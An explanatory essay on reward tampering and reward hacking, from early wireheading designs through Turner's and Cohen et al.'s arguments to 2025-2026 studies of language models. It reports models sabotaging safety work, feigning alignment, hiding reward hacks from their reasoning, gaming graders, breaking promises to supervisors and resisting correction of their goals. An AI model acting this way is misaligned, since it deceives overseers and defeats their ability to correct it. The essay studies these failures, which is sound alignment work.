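Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposed that an agent should calculate utility from its model of the world instead of from its observations. He gave the example of his dogs, which he couldn't see but believed were resting in the kitchen, and he judged their happiness by that belief. Watching a film on television would change his observations but not his belief about the dogs.

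The agent first finds the program that best explains its history:

$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_{q} P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

$P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that program $q$ would produce the history $h$, and $\rho(q)$ is the program's prior probability, which is higher for shorter programs. The agent then calculates utility from the internal states of the winning program, $q_0$:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q_0)\, u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

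Each $z$ is a sequence of internal states that the program may have passed through. For the can robot, these states might include the number of cans in the bin. Suppose that, according to its model, the probability of a new can is 0.98 when a tick follows a search and 0 when a tick follows a press. A press then raises the reading by 1 but does not change the utility.

Hibbard also wanted to show that such an agent would keep its sensors working. In one example, the agent can observe a switch that holds its position for four steps and then takes a random one. The agent gets a utility of 1 each time it predicts the position correctly. If it watches the switch, it is right on three steps in four and half the time on the remaining step, so its utility averages 0.875. If it overwrites its observations, it can only guess, and the average falls to 0.5.

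The argument works only if the world is partly unpredictable. Hibbard admits that an agent with an accurate model of a fully predictable world would have no further reason to observe that world. He demonstrates his approach with two small examples but does not prove a general result about self-delusion.

The designer also has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, which is a harder problem. Hibbard suggests using descriptions that the agent would later match to parts of the model, as in "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". If nothing in the model fits the description, the agent fails or keeps searching. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, add that designers may not be able to read the model if it is a neural network. They also construct a utility function over states of the world that still favours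 self-delusion, because it includes the state of the agent's sensor in what it scores. Hibbard's method therefore protects the robot only if its utility depends on the cans and not on the counter, which is also part of the world.

These two papers soon gave other writers a reason to set reward maximizers aside. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* cites both to support its assumption that an advanced AI will have a utility function over states of affairs.

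### Wireheading as one kind of reward hacking

In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues reframed accidents as practical problems for machine learning in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They treated wireheading as one of several sources of reward hacking. Others included goals that the agent can only partly observe, and measures that stop tracking success once an agent optimizes them. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its camera.

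Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, credit the earlier paper with showing that corrupt reward is likely to affect much more limited systems than earlier writers on wireheading had in mind. Their first example is a program that Amodei and Jack Clark trained to race a boat in a video game. It learned to circle in a small lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, and it lost every race. The program could have learned this without representing its reward or wanting it.

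Amodei and colleagues proposed partial defences instead of a new kind of agent. Designers could cap the reward, combine several rewards, or leave an obvious loophole as a tripwire and watch whether the agent uses it. They could also penalize an agent for *planning* to replace its reward function, since a penalty would come too late once the agent had replaced it. Each defence blocks only some ways of exploiting the reward, and a capable agent might find another. The category of reward hacking also covers very different faults. Moving the can counter out of reach stops the robot from pressing it, but protecting the scoring system would not have changed the boat's behaviour, because the boat never tampered with it.

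### The written reward as evidence

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues at Berkeley proposed a different repair in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. In the cooperative version, a person and a robot play a game in which both get the same payoff, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot has to work out what the person wants from what the person does, and it receives no separate reward signal that it could take control of.

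Suppose the can robot thinks it equally likely that the manager wants cans collected or wants the counter to tick. Searching earns 0.5 per step either way, because each can also makes the counter tick. Pressing earns 1 if she wants ticks and 0 if she wants cans, so it also averages 0.5. The robot then sees her walk past the counter to pick up a can. If a manager who wants cans would do this nine times in ten, and one who wants ticks only once in ten, the probability that she wants ticks falls to 0.1. Pressing now averages 0.1 per step, so the robot searches.

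The calculation assumes that the robot sees her actions correctly. Everitt and colleagues describe a case in which it does not. A person prefers one room, but the robot's senses fail in the other, where it always sees the person trying to stay. The person's real attempts to leave succeed half the time. The robot would observe the same thing if its senses worked and the person tried to stay but succeeded only half the time, so it can't tell the two explanations apart by watching. If it thinks faulty senses are less likely than working ones, it will stay in the wrong room forever. But Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this trap is much more contrived than one for an ordinary reward maximizer.

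In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied the same reasoning to a reward function that a designer has already written. They assume the designer chose it because it produces good behaviour in the environments the designer had in mind. The reward function is therefore strong evidence of what the designer wants in those environments, but weak evidence about anything they lacked. In their main example, a robot's designer writes rewards for crossing grass and dirt without thinking of lava. When the robot later meets lava, it infers that the written reward is weak evidence about this terrain and goes round.

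If the can robot's designer tested +1 per tick in an office where the counter was locked in a cupboard, the rule worked equally well whether the designer cared about cans or ticks. The robot therefore still gives each hypothesis 50%, and pressing still averages 0.5, the same as searching. It needs caution to break the tie. If it plans for the less favourable hypothesis, it values pressing at 0 and searching at 0.5. However, a cautious robot may also avoid new things that its designer would have liked. The robot must also be able to represent the difference between a can and a tick, since it cannot be uncertain about a distinction it does not make.

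### Evidence that an agent can forge

Everitt and Hutter proposed value reinforcement learning, in which a person or program still sends rewards, but the agent treats them as evidence about a hidden utility function. They proved that this change alone does not prevent wireheading, because without a further restriction the agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximizer does.

In one example, a chess program can either reach a neutral position, worth 0, or lose. It assigns a probability of 2/3 to a utility function that scores losing at −1, and 1/3 to one that scores losing at +1. If it loses on purpose and sets its reward sensor to always read 1, only the second function fits the evidence, so it expects a utility of 1 from losing. The program has made the less likely goal look certain because that goal is easier to satisfy.

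To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter compare two of the agent's own predictions. $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability that it will *observe* reward $r$ in state $s$, and $C(r \mid s)$ is the probability that $r$ is what the state *deserves*, given its present beliefs about the goal. The agent may take an action only if

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

for every reward $r$ and every state $s$ to which the action might lead. With its sensor fixed at 1, the chess program is certain to observe 1 after losing, but thinks that losing deserves 1 with a probability of only 1/3. The rule therefore forbids the trick. With a working sensor, losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the program prefers the neutral position.

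For permitted actions, the value formula reduces to

$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{u} C(u)\, u(s)$$

which no longer contains the reward. The agent can still learn from the rewards it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge. Deciding to look should not change anyone's belief about whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should.

The designer does not have to list the actions that count as wireheading. But the two predictions must agree whenever the sensor works properly, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to ensure this in general. In a simulation with 20 states, they calibrated the agent using two states where they knew the sensor worked. An ordinary reward maximizer always chose a state with its sensor stuck at the maximum. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with a working sensor. Their proof covers a single action followed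 by a single reward, and they left longer sequences for later work.

### When any reading might be wrong

In a 2017 paper, Everitt and colleagues study what an agent can learn if it cannot trust its rewards. They add a corruption function to the Markov decision process, so that each state has a true reward and an observed reward that may differ from it. One of their examples is a house robot that gets the maximum observed reward in the shower because water short-circuits its sensor. They measure an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew the facts from the start.

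Without some limit on what the corruption can do, the agent can't tell what its true reward is. Suppose the can robot observes a reward of 1 for each step at the counter and 0.5 for each step of searching. Both readings may be right, or the counter reading may be corrupt and a step there really worth 0. The robot would see the same numbers either way.

| Plan for ten steps | Regret if the readings are right | Regret if the counter is corrupt |
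|---|---|---|
| Always press | 0 | 5 |
| Always search | 5 | 0 |
| Five steps of each | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The robot's lowest achievable worst-case regret is 2.5, half that of the worst plan. Everitt and colleagues prove a general form of this result, which they call a no-free-lunch theorem. If every true reward function and every form of corruption is possible, no policy can get its worst-case regret below half the maximum. The proof pairs each world with another in which every true reward $r$ becomes $1 - r$ and the corruption hides the change, so whatever a policy gains in one world, it loses in the other.

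Even an agent that aims at true reward and treats its observations only as evidence can do badly. Everitt and colleagues construct environments with at most two corrupt states and many good ones, in which this agent's regret per step approaches $1 - 1/n$, where $n$ is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, both this agent and an ordinary reward maximizer lose 99% of the reward they could have had.

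They attribute the difficulty to a standard agent learning about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so nothing outside the shower can contradict the reading inside it. They propose letting the agent learn about a state from elsewhere, for example by asking a supervisor back in the laboratory, watching people or reading stories. If at most $q$ states corrupt what the agent observes, it can learn a state's true reward from any one state that it knows to be safe, or by majority vote from more than $2q$ states. With at most one corrupt state, three are enough, so if the reading at the counter gives a press a value of 1 but the manager in the kitchen and a handbook at the charging dock both give it 0, the robot can believe the manager and the handbook.

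Everitt and colleagues conclude that agents with several sources of evidence are likely to be the safest, and note that people also learn values from pleasure and pain, watching others, stories and their parents. The vote works only if the errors depend on where the agent is. If the manager and the person who wrote the handbook share a mistaken belief about cans, the robot will get the same wrong information everywhere, and the vote will favor the mistaken belief. Everitt and colleagues accept that such mistakes probably need a different analysis.

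For agents with no other source of evidence, they suggest quantilization, which means choosing at random among states with a high observed reward. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, and good states are common and easy to stay in, regret per step is at most about 0.06. They offer a version for more realistic environments only as theory, because running it would take far too much data and computation.

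### Judging the future by the present rule

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021; first released in 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with the function's input. The can robot could do the first by rewriting the rule in its software so that every step earns 1, or the second by leaving the rule alone and pressing the counter.

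Their first remedy for tampering with the function comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite any part of themselves. At step $k$, a standard agent adds up the rewards it expects to receive, which depend on whatever reward function is in place at each later step $t$. The alternative is to score the whole future with the function in place now:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \quad \text{becomes} \quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

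Here $S_t$ is the state at step $t$, $\Theta_t$ is the reward function in place at that step, and $m$ is the last step. Over ten steps, a standard robot gets 10 if it rewrites its rule and then stands still, and 5 if it searches. A robot that optimizes its current reward function gives the first future 0 because it finds no cans there. The formula builds in the behaviour that Yudkowsky had expected in 2001 of an AI that understood its own goal system.

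But it may also make the agent resist correction. A robot that foresees its manager changing the rule can expect that it will later stop collecting cans, which is bad by the present rule. Everitt and colleagues show the difference in a small grid world containing rocks and diamonds. The intended task is to gather diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. Walking past the user corrects the reward function, and the agent can also change it by stepping on certain squares.

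| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Standard reward maximizer | Changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both |
| Optimizes the current function and plans for later changes to it | Leaves the function alone and avoids the user |
| Optimizes the current function and ignores later changes to it | Neither changes the function nor avoids the user |

An agent that ignores later changes to its reward function is easier to correct but does nothing to protect that function from accidents. It may also leave itself unable to achieve whatever goal it gets next. The can robot might crush every can it finds, even if the manager is about to ask for them intact. The results also require that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions. If people or other machines can inspect the function, for example, the agent may have an incentive to change it to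 look cooperative.

None of this stops the robot from pressing its counter, because the present rule will fully reward a false reading. To address this, Everitt and colleagues return to Hibbard's idea and apply the reward function to the agent's beliefs. In another version of the grid world, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera. It knows where the pictures came from, so its beliefs about the real diamonds need not change. However, the reward function must be able to interpret those beliefs correctly, or the agent may find a belief that the function misinterprets.

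The paper also covers agents that try to learn the intended reward directly, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The agent never observes that reward, so it cannot learn from data how a person's behaviour relates to it, and the designer has to specify the relationship. If the specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a correction as uninformative. Such an agent also has a reason to gather information, and might forcefully interrogate its user to get it.

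Everitt and colleagues deliberately exclude cases where the reward function is wrong. If it gives +1 for taking full drinks from people's desks, a robot will take them even if it never tampers with anything. The researchers also leave it to later work to turn their designs into practical algorithms.

### What the repairs kept

These designs are compatible with the claim that an agent built to maximize a signal will pursue it. They avoid the problem by building a different agent, so they don't show whether ordinary training produces one that wants reward. They differ more on the task-definition claim.

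| Proposal | Does reward define the task? | Can a single number express the goal? | Does the agent pursue its reward signal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dewey's value learner | No, an unknown utility function does | Yes, for each history | No |
| Hibbard's model-based utility | No, a utility function over the agent's model does | Yes, if the description finds a match | No |
| *Concrete Problems* | Only as a fallible statement of what the designer meant | Takes no general position | It need not, for reward hacking to occur |
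| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Yes, but only the person knows the reward function | Yes | It receives none |
| Inverse reward design | The intended reward does, and the written one is evidence | Yes | No |
| Value reinforcement learning | No, the signal is evidence about a utility function | Yes | Only without the restriction on its actions |
| Corrupt-reward process | The true reward does, and the observed one may not | Yes, for each state | Depends on the agent |
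| Current-reward-function optimization | The intended function does, and the agent follows its present one | Yes | No, it pursues what the present function scores |

Almost every proposal keeps some form of the expressive claim. The researchers located the number in a utility function, a model or a person's mind instead of the reward signal, but they still assumed that one number could represent the goal. An office manager who can't say how many cans a given amount of quiet is worth would be a problem for nearly all of these proposals.

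### Work from 2025 and 2026

Some recent work questions or drops this assumption. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a separate reward function for each value. For each value in turn, people or agents compare pairs of trajectories by how well they serve that value, and a neural network learns to reproduce the comparisons. In the office, one network could score tidiness and another quiet. The manager then doesn't have to merge the two while she is still explaining them, although the robot will need some way to weigh them when it has to choose.

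In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) prove that, under broad conditions, agents uncertain about their own values gain strictly positive expected utility from pausing to refine them before acting. The can robot that stopped to ask which room to clear gained for a similar reason, but it was learning someone else's values, so the theorem supports reflection more directly than it supports deference to a designer.

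*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) criticizes inverse reinforcement learning for modeling a person as a reinforcement learning agent and treating the inferred reward function as that person's utility function. The paper argues that this confuses reward with value in human psychology and flattens interdependent values into a single scale. A robot also needs to know *why* someone values an outcome. For example, a manager may want cans removed because she wants the office to look nice. If a colleague builds a sculpture out of cans, a robot that knows only how much the manager values removing each can will take it apart, while one that knows her reason may leave it standing.

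## Does an agent trained on reward come to want reward?

Most designs to prevent tampering assume an agent that would otherwise pursue its reward signal. AIXI does so by definition, but in practice engineers train neural networks, and what a network pursues depends on how training changes it. In his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target", the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that training usually won't produce a machine that wants reward, and that much of the field had misdescribed its own agents.

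### What a reward does to a policy

Turner's argument mainly concerns methods that adjust a policy directly. The simplest is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. After each action, the algorithm changes the policy's parameters $\theta$, the numbers that determine how likely each action is:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)$$

The last term is the direction of change that would make the action just taken more likely. The small step size $\alpha$ and the return $G_t$ scale the change. A return of 2 moves the parameters twice as far as a return of 1, a return of 0 doesn't change them, and a negative return makes the action less likely. Although the return affects the update, it is not an input to the policy $\pi_\theta$.

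Suppose the can robot chooses only between searching and pressing its counter, and presses 1% of the time. Its policy gives each action an adjustable score, and an action's probability is proportional to $e$ raised to its score. The step size is 0.1, and to keep the arithmetic short, only the next reward counts. When a search finds a can, the probability of pressing falls from 1% to 0.998%. When a search finds nothing, the probability doesn't change. When the robot presses the counter, it earns a reward of 1 and the probability of pressing rises from 1% to about 1.2%.

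Every update that favours pressing therefore follows a press. If the counter sits in a locked cupboard throughout training, the robot never receives such an update, even though pressing would earn twice as much as searching. If the robot can reach the counter and presses it with probability $p$, that probability rises at each step by an average of about

$$\alpha\, p^2 (1-p)^2$$

The square of $p$ appears because, when $p$ is small, the robot rarely presses and learns only a little each time it does. Starting from 1%, the robot needs roughly a thousand steps before it presses half the time. Starting from 0.1%, it needs roughly ten thousand, and starting from zero, it never reaches that rate.

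In real training, an action can become more likely before the robot has ever tried it. Many versions of the algorithm subtract an average from the return, so a search with a below-average return makes every other action slightly more likely. These changes roughly cancel out over many searches. A neural network also uses the same parameters in many situations, so a robot that has learned to press lift buttons might press the counter without any practice.

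Even once the robot mostly presses the counter, the update does not show what it wants. Engineers could find out more by disconnecting the counter and sending the reward through a switch by the door. A robot that keeps pressing the disconnected counter has learned to press counters, while one that knows about the new wiring and goes to the switch is much more likely to want reward.

### Turner's case

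Turner argues that agents trained in this way will not come to value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake. He also argues that designers should not read a reward function as a statement of how good each outcome is. On his view, a reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it, so what matters is which routines the rewards build. Rewarding a robot for binning rubbish, for example, builds routines for recognizing rubbish and carrying it to the bin.

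Turner considers a robot that has learned to put rubbish away and then discovers a button that delivers its reward. The robot can predict that pressing the button would train it to press again, and that it would then stop putting rubbish away. If it cares about putting rubbish away, it has a reason to leave the button alone. This resembles Yudkowsky's 2001 argument, but Turner applies it to goals produced by training. His version depends on the robot acquiring the goal before it gets near the button, so he recommends keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee the consequences of pressing it, as parents keep drugs away from a small child.

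Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing agents that seek it, just as evolution selected animals for reproductive success without making them want it. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that reliably comes with reward. If the robot gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red things.

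Turner also argues that the convergence proofs for Q-learning and related methods don't show that a real agent will come to want reward. The proofs say that the learner will converge on the best policy, which would include travelling across the world to take a very rewarding drug if one existed there. But they require the learner to try everything, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself. People who understand what a drug would do to them can decide never to take it, and so never learn from its effects.

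He stated most of the limits of his claim himself. He accepts that AIXI would seize its reward, that some people care about pleasure for its own sake, and that trained agents may acquire a weaker, secondary interest in reward. In 2023 he added a note restricting the essay to methods like REINFORCE that adjust a policy without planning through a model of the world. In 2025 he withdrew one of his arguments, which assumed that an agent would have no thoughts about reward to reinforce early in training. But a language model has been trained on text about reward, and about machines that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins.

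### Did the field misdescribe its agents?

Turner blames textbooks and prominent papers for presenting reward as the thing a trained agent is trying to get. He quotes Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's description of the agent's job and the central hypothesis of *Reward is Enough*. He counts Sutton and Barto among those who made the mistake, and says he believed it himself after a doctorate in the theory of reinforcement learning.

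Critics replied that such sentences are correct as they stand. Researchers divide the work so that one person chooses a reward function to represent the task, and another looks for an algorithm that scores well on it. If an algorithm didn't produce high reward, they would replace it. In that sense, the agent's purpose is to maximize reward, however it works internally, just as a lift's purpose is to carry passengers.

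Another critic suggested dropping the phrase "the agent's optimization target" because it could refer to the target of either the learning algorithm or the policy it produces. REINFORCE is designed to raise expected return, but the resulting policy need not have that goal. The critic predicted that most reinforcement learning researchers would give sensible answers if asked about the two separately.

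Both replies defend the claim that reward defines the task, which Turner need not deny. They defend the textbook's phrase "sole objective" less well, because it can also be read as a claim about the agent's motive. Turner's evidence is mostly quotations that fit either reading, so it is better evidence that the wording makes the mistake easy than of how many experts made it.

The reply that better optimizers approach the best policy is more serious, because it concerns behaviour. In an office with a reachable counter, the policy with the highest return is to press it. The more thoroughly an algorithm explores and the longer it runs, the closer the trained robot should come to that policy, whatever the robot wants. Turner's answer about drugs works for a robot that can hurt itself, but less well for a program that practises in disposable copies of a computer system, where a disastrous experiment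 loses only the time it takes to start again.

### An agent that tests where its reward comes from

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne reached a much more alarming conclusion in "Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward", also published in 2022. They consider an agent that has to learn from experience what produces its reward, and make six assumptions:

- The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person would.
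- It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on that understanding.
- It has no strong built-in bias towards the goal its designers intended, as opposed to a goal that concerns the physical process delivering the reward.
- An experiment to tell these two goals apart would cost it little.
- If no theoretical argument rules out intervening in the reward, an agent with enough possible actions can probably find a way.
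- A sufficiently advanced agent can beat less capable opponents, including people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

The third and fourth assumptions matter most for the can robot. During training, every can it found also moved the counter, so its experience fits both "cans bring reward" and "the counter's reading brings reward". One press would settle the question. If the counter is what matters, the robot can go on pressing for a return of 10. If not, it has lost one step and can go back to searching, which is then worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. If $p$ is the probability it gives to the counter, testing is better than searching when

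$$10p + 4.5(1-p) > 5, \quad \text{so} \quad p > \frac{1}{11}$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold falls to 1 in 101, so a farsighted robot should run the experiment even if it is almost sure that only cans count. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne conclude that such an agent would probably take control of its reward and then use any resources it could get to protect that control, with catastrophic results for people. The argument resembles the delusion box, but here the agent discovers the opportunity through its own experiment.

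The conclusion is compatible with Turner's argument because the two concern different agents. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's agent treats reward as information about its goal and plans to achieve whatever goal that information indicates. Turner's robot, which cares about rubbish, has no reason to run the experiment, because neither result would change what it wants. Assumptions about how well an agent reasons cannot settle which of these agents training produces, so the evidence has to come from trained systems.

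### The coin at the end of the level

An early experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end. Only the coin gave reward. When they tested the agent on levels with the coin somewhere else, it was still good at jumping over obstacles and avoiding enemies, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

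Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The reward function was correct and the agent did not tamper with anything, but two descriptions of success had coincided throughout training, and the network learned the unintended one. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, the failure became much less common.

CoinRun illustrates Turner's point about selection, since training on reward produced an agent that followed something that came with reward. It also shows that a network can be strongly biased toward one of two goals that fit its experience equally well, which bears on Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's third assumption. It is weaker evidence that the agent did not want reward, because an agent that wanted reward and believed it lay at the end of the level would have run to the same place. A small network trained on one game probably had no such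 desire or belief, but the test could not rule them out.

### Three findings about language models

The question is more pressing for language models because they have a concept of a grader and developers now train them heavily on tasks that a program marks automatically. Reports about them tend to use "reward hacking" and "reward-seeking" for several things that need different evidence.

A model that *exploits a flawed test* gets a high score without doing the task. The program that circled the lagoon in a boat race did this without any idea that it was being scored. A model that *reasons about the grader* has beliefs about the process that scores it and uses them to decide what to do. A model that *values reward for its own sake* would pursue reward even when reward served no other purpose. Only finding a model of this last kind would fully confirm that an agent trained on reward can come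 to want it.

### Exploits that spread, and exploits that go quiet

In November 2025 researchers at Anthropic published "Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL". They gave a pretrained model information about ways to pass programming tests without solving the problem. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's own training runs, choosing tasks they knew could be passed this way. The model learned to cheat on them.

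It also behaved worse in situations unrelated to the tests. When asked to work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. Half of its responses to questions about its goals included reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks it carried out on its own.

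The most informative result came when the researchers told the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%. The reward rule and the way the model earned its reward had not changed, so the drop is hard to explain if training simply instils a desire for whatever the reward measures. The result fits Turner's second claim better, since what the model learned depended on the thinking that the reward strengthened.

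The study shows that a model's habit of exploiting flawed tests can spread into broader misconduct. But sabotaging a safety project earned no reward in the evaluation, so the study does not show that the model values reward.

A small training run at Google, which did not contribute to any released model, shows how exploits can become harder to see. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. During training, features of the model's solutions that go with reward hacking became 26% more common, while words about hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning, according to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

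The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to about 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. The model learned to exploit tests without mentioning it, which made its written reasoning a less reliable record of its exploits. Someone who counted only the mentions would have thought the problem was shrinking.

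On 6 December 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Less cheating would be welcome, but it is weak evidence about motive, because a model that has stopped wanting high scores and one that expects cheating to lower its score would both cheat less.

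### Reasoning about the grader

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI looked at how this kind of reasoning develops. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the story the model has been given, as when a player in a tabletop game uses knowledge the character would not have. They followed OpenAI's o3 model through part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training.

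Metagaming became more common in tests of both ability and alignment, though the training had included no alignment tests. On the alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. In one scenario about falsifying records, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning barely changed, so longer reasoning alone does not explain the increase. In some cases the model wrote explicitly about maximizing its final reward, and once added that "we only care about grade for this conversation."

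Successful reward hacking remained very rare over the same stretch of training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also ran some of the evaluations from Anthropic's November study and found no misaligned behaviour on them. o3 increasingly reasoned about its scoring but didn't exploit it much, while the boat program exploited its score with no such reasoning, so evidence of one behaviour is not evidence of the other.

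Safety training had mixed effects. Between the late stage of this training and the released model, metagaming in the scenario about records fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of responses, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. On an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test where a high score would lead to restrictions on the model, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that even the large fall in the records scenario is ambiguous, because the model may have changed its reasons or may have stopped writing them down.

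An agent's written mentions of reward are ambiguous in another way. An agent that writes "To get a higher reward, I should do X" might be talking loosely about doing well, imitating how machines talk in stories, describing a step towards some other goal, or expressing a real desire for reward. Turner lists these possibilities, and reading more transcripts will not show which one is right.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

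Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about their grader, so that they would not have to rely on what the models write. They trained the models on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts describing what the grader rewards, and left the models to infer how to act. They did not put the grader's preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognize a test.

Their simplest experiments used matters of programming style, such as two equivalent ways of building a list. A model that learns that the grader likes one style may adopt it because it assumes that users like it too. To rule this out, the invented documents always gave the grader and another party opposite preferences. Let $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ be the rate at which a model uses style $f$ when it believes that the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the other party $D$ prefers the alternative. Højmark and colleagues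 trained a second copy with the preferences swapped and compared the two:

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. To check the method, they trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, then tested whether the gap showed which party each model was trained to please. It did for all three models on short programming tasks. On the other three kinds of task, it failed for the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to an existing lean towards the grader that the model's training had to overcome.

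The researchers then applied the method to four stages of o3's training. On average, the gaps in favour of the grader grew as training went on, while the gaps between other pairs, such as users and leadership, changed much less. The later models are therefore unlikely to have merely become better at absorbing documents.

The results for honesty are more worrying. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and can finish it only by breaking the promise. Some copies of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the reverse.

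| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model nearly always kept its word when it believed the grader wanted honesty, but its honesty depended on that belief far more than the early model's did. A second task, about falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

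Learning to exploit tests also made models more responsive to the grader. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the average gap on list-building style rose from 33 to 86 points after outside researchers trained it to reward-hack. For another model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. A model could still learn one narrow trick without becoming more responsive to graders in general.

Evidence from inside a model supports the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic researchers found an internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5 and pushed the model's activity away from it during training. The model's behaviour changed and its reward fell, so the representation was helping it to score well.

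These experiments are the best evidence so far for something close to the motivational claim. In 2019 Mikulik observed that a standard policy chooses its actions without using the reward. The late o3 model still did not need to receive a reward to act, but its choices depended on what it thought would earn one. Højmark and colleagues did not try to establish why. Their definition of reward-seeking covers both a model that wants approval for its own sake and one that wants it to protect another aim, for example by avoiding further training. They also limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested, mostly programming.

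### Models that think about being trained

In October 2026, Højmark and Newman of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported a different kind of reasoning in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. They found that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally considers how its actions might change later models through training. They had not tried to elicit this, and the tasks did not mention training. In some cases the model reasoned that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later, and took this into account.

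This is close to the reasoning that Turner gave his imaginary robot, which left the button alone because pressing it would change what the robot cared about. To a model that reasons this way, reward shapes its future behavior, and it may prefer less of it. *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* describes similar reasoning during training, including cases where the model asked for its output to be left out of training or to receive a negative reward. A model that valued reward above everything else would be unlikely to make such requests, although it might conceivably ask for a penalty to impress a grader.

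GLM-5.3 seemed to think its developers would approve of the goals it was protecting, but a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning and behave well during training so that training left those goals unchanged. Højmark and Newman guess that the reasoning developed from metagaming and reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. If they are right, thinking about the grader can lead a model to care about something other than the grade.

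| Study | Exploiting a flawed test | Reasoning about the grader | Valuing reward for its own sake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Yes, and it led to other misconduct | Not the main subject | Not shown |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | Very rare in the training studied | Yes, and increasingly | Not shown |
| Højmark and colleagues, July 2026 | Yes, in models that others had trained to do it | Yes, and it changed what models did | Not separated from wanting reward as a means |
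| Google, October 2026 | Yes, increasingly without mentioning it | Not the subject of this run | Not shown |
| Højmark and Newman, October 2026 | Not the subject | Yes, mainly about the effects of training | Not shown, and some reasoning points the other way |

### What would count as wanting reward?

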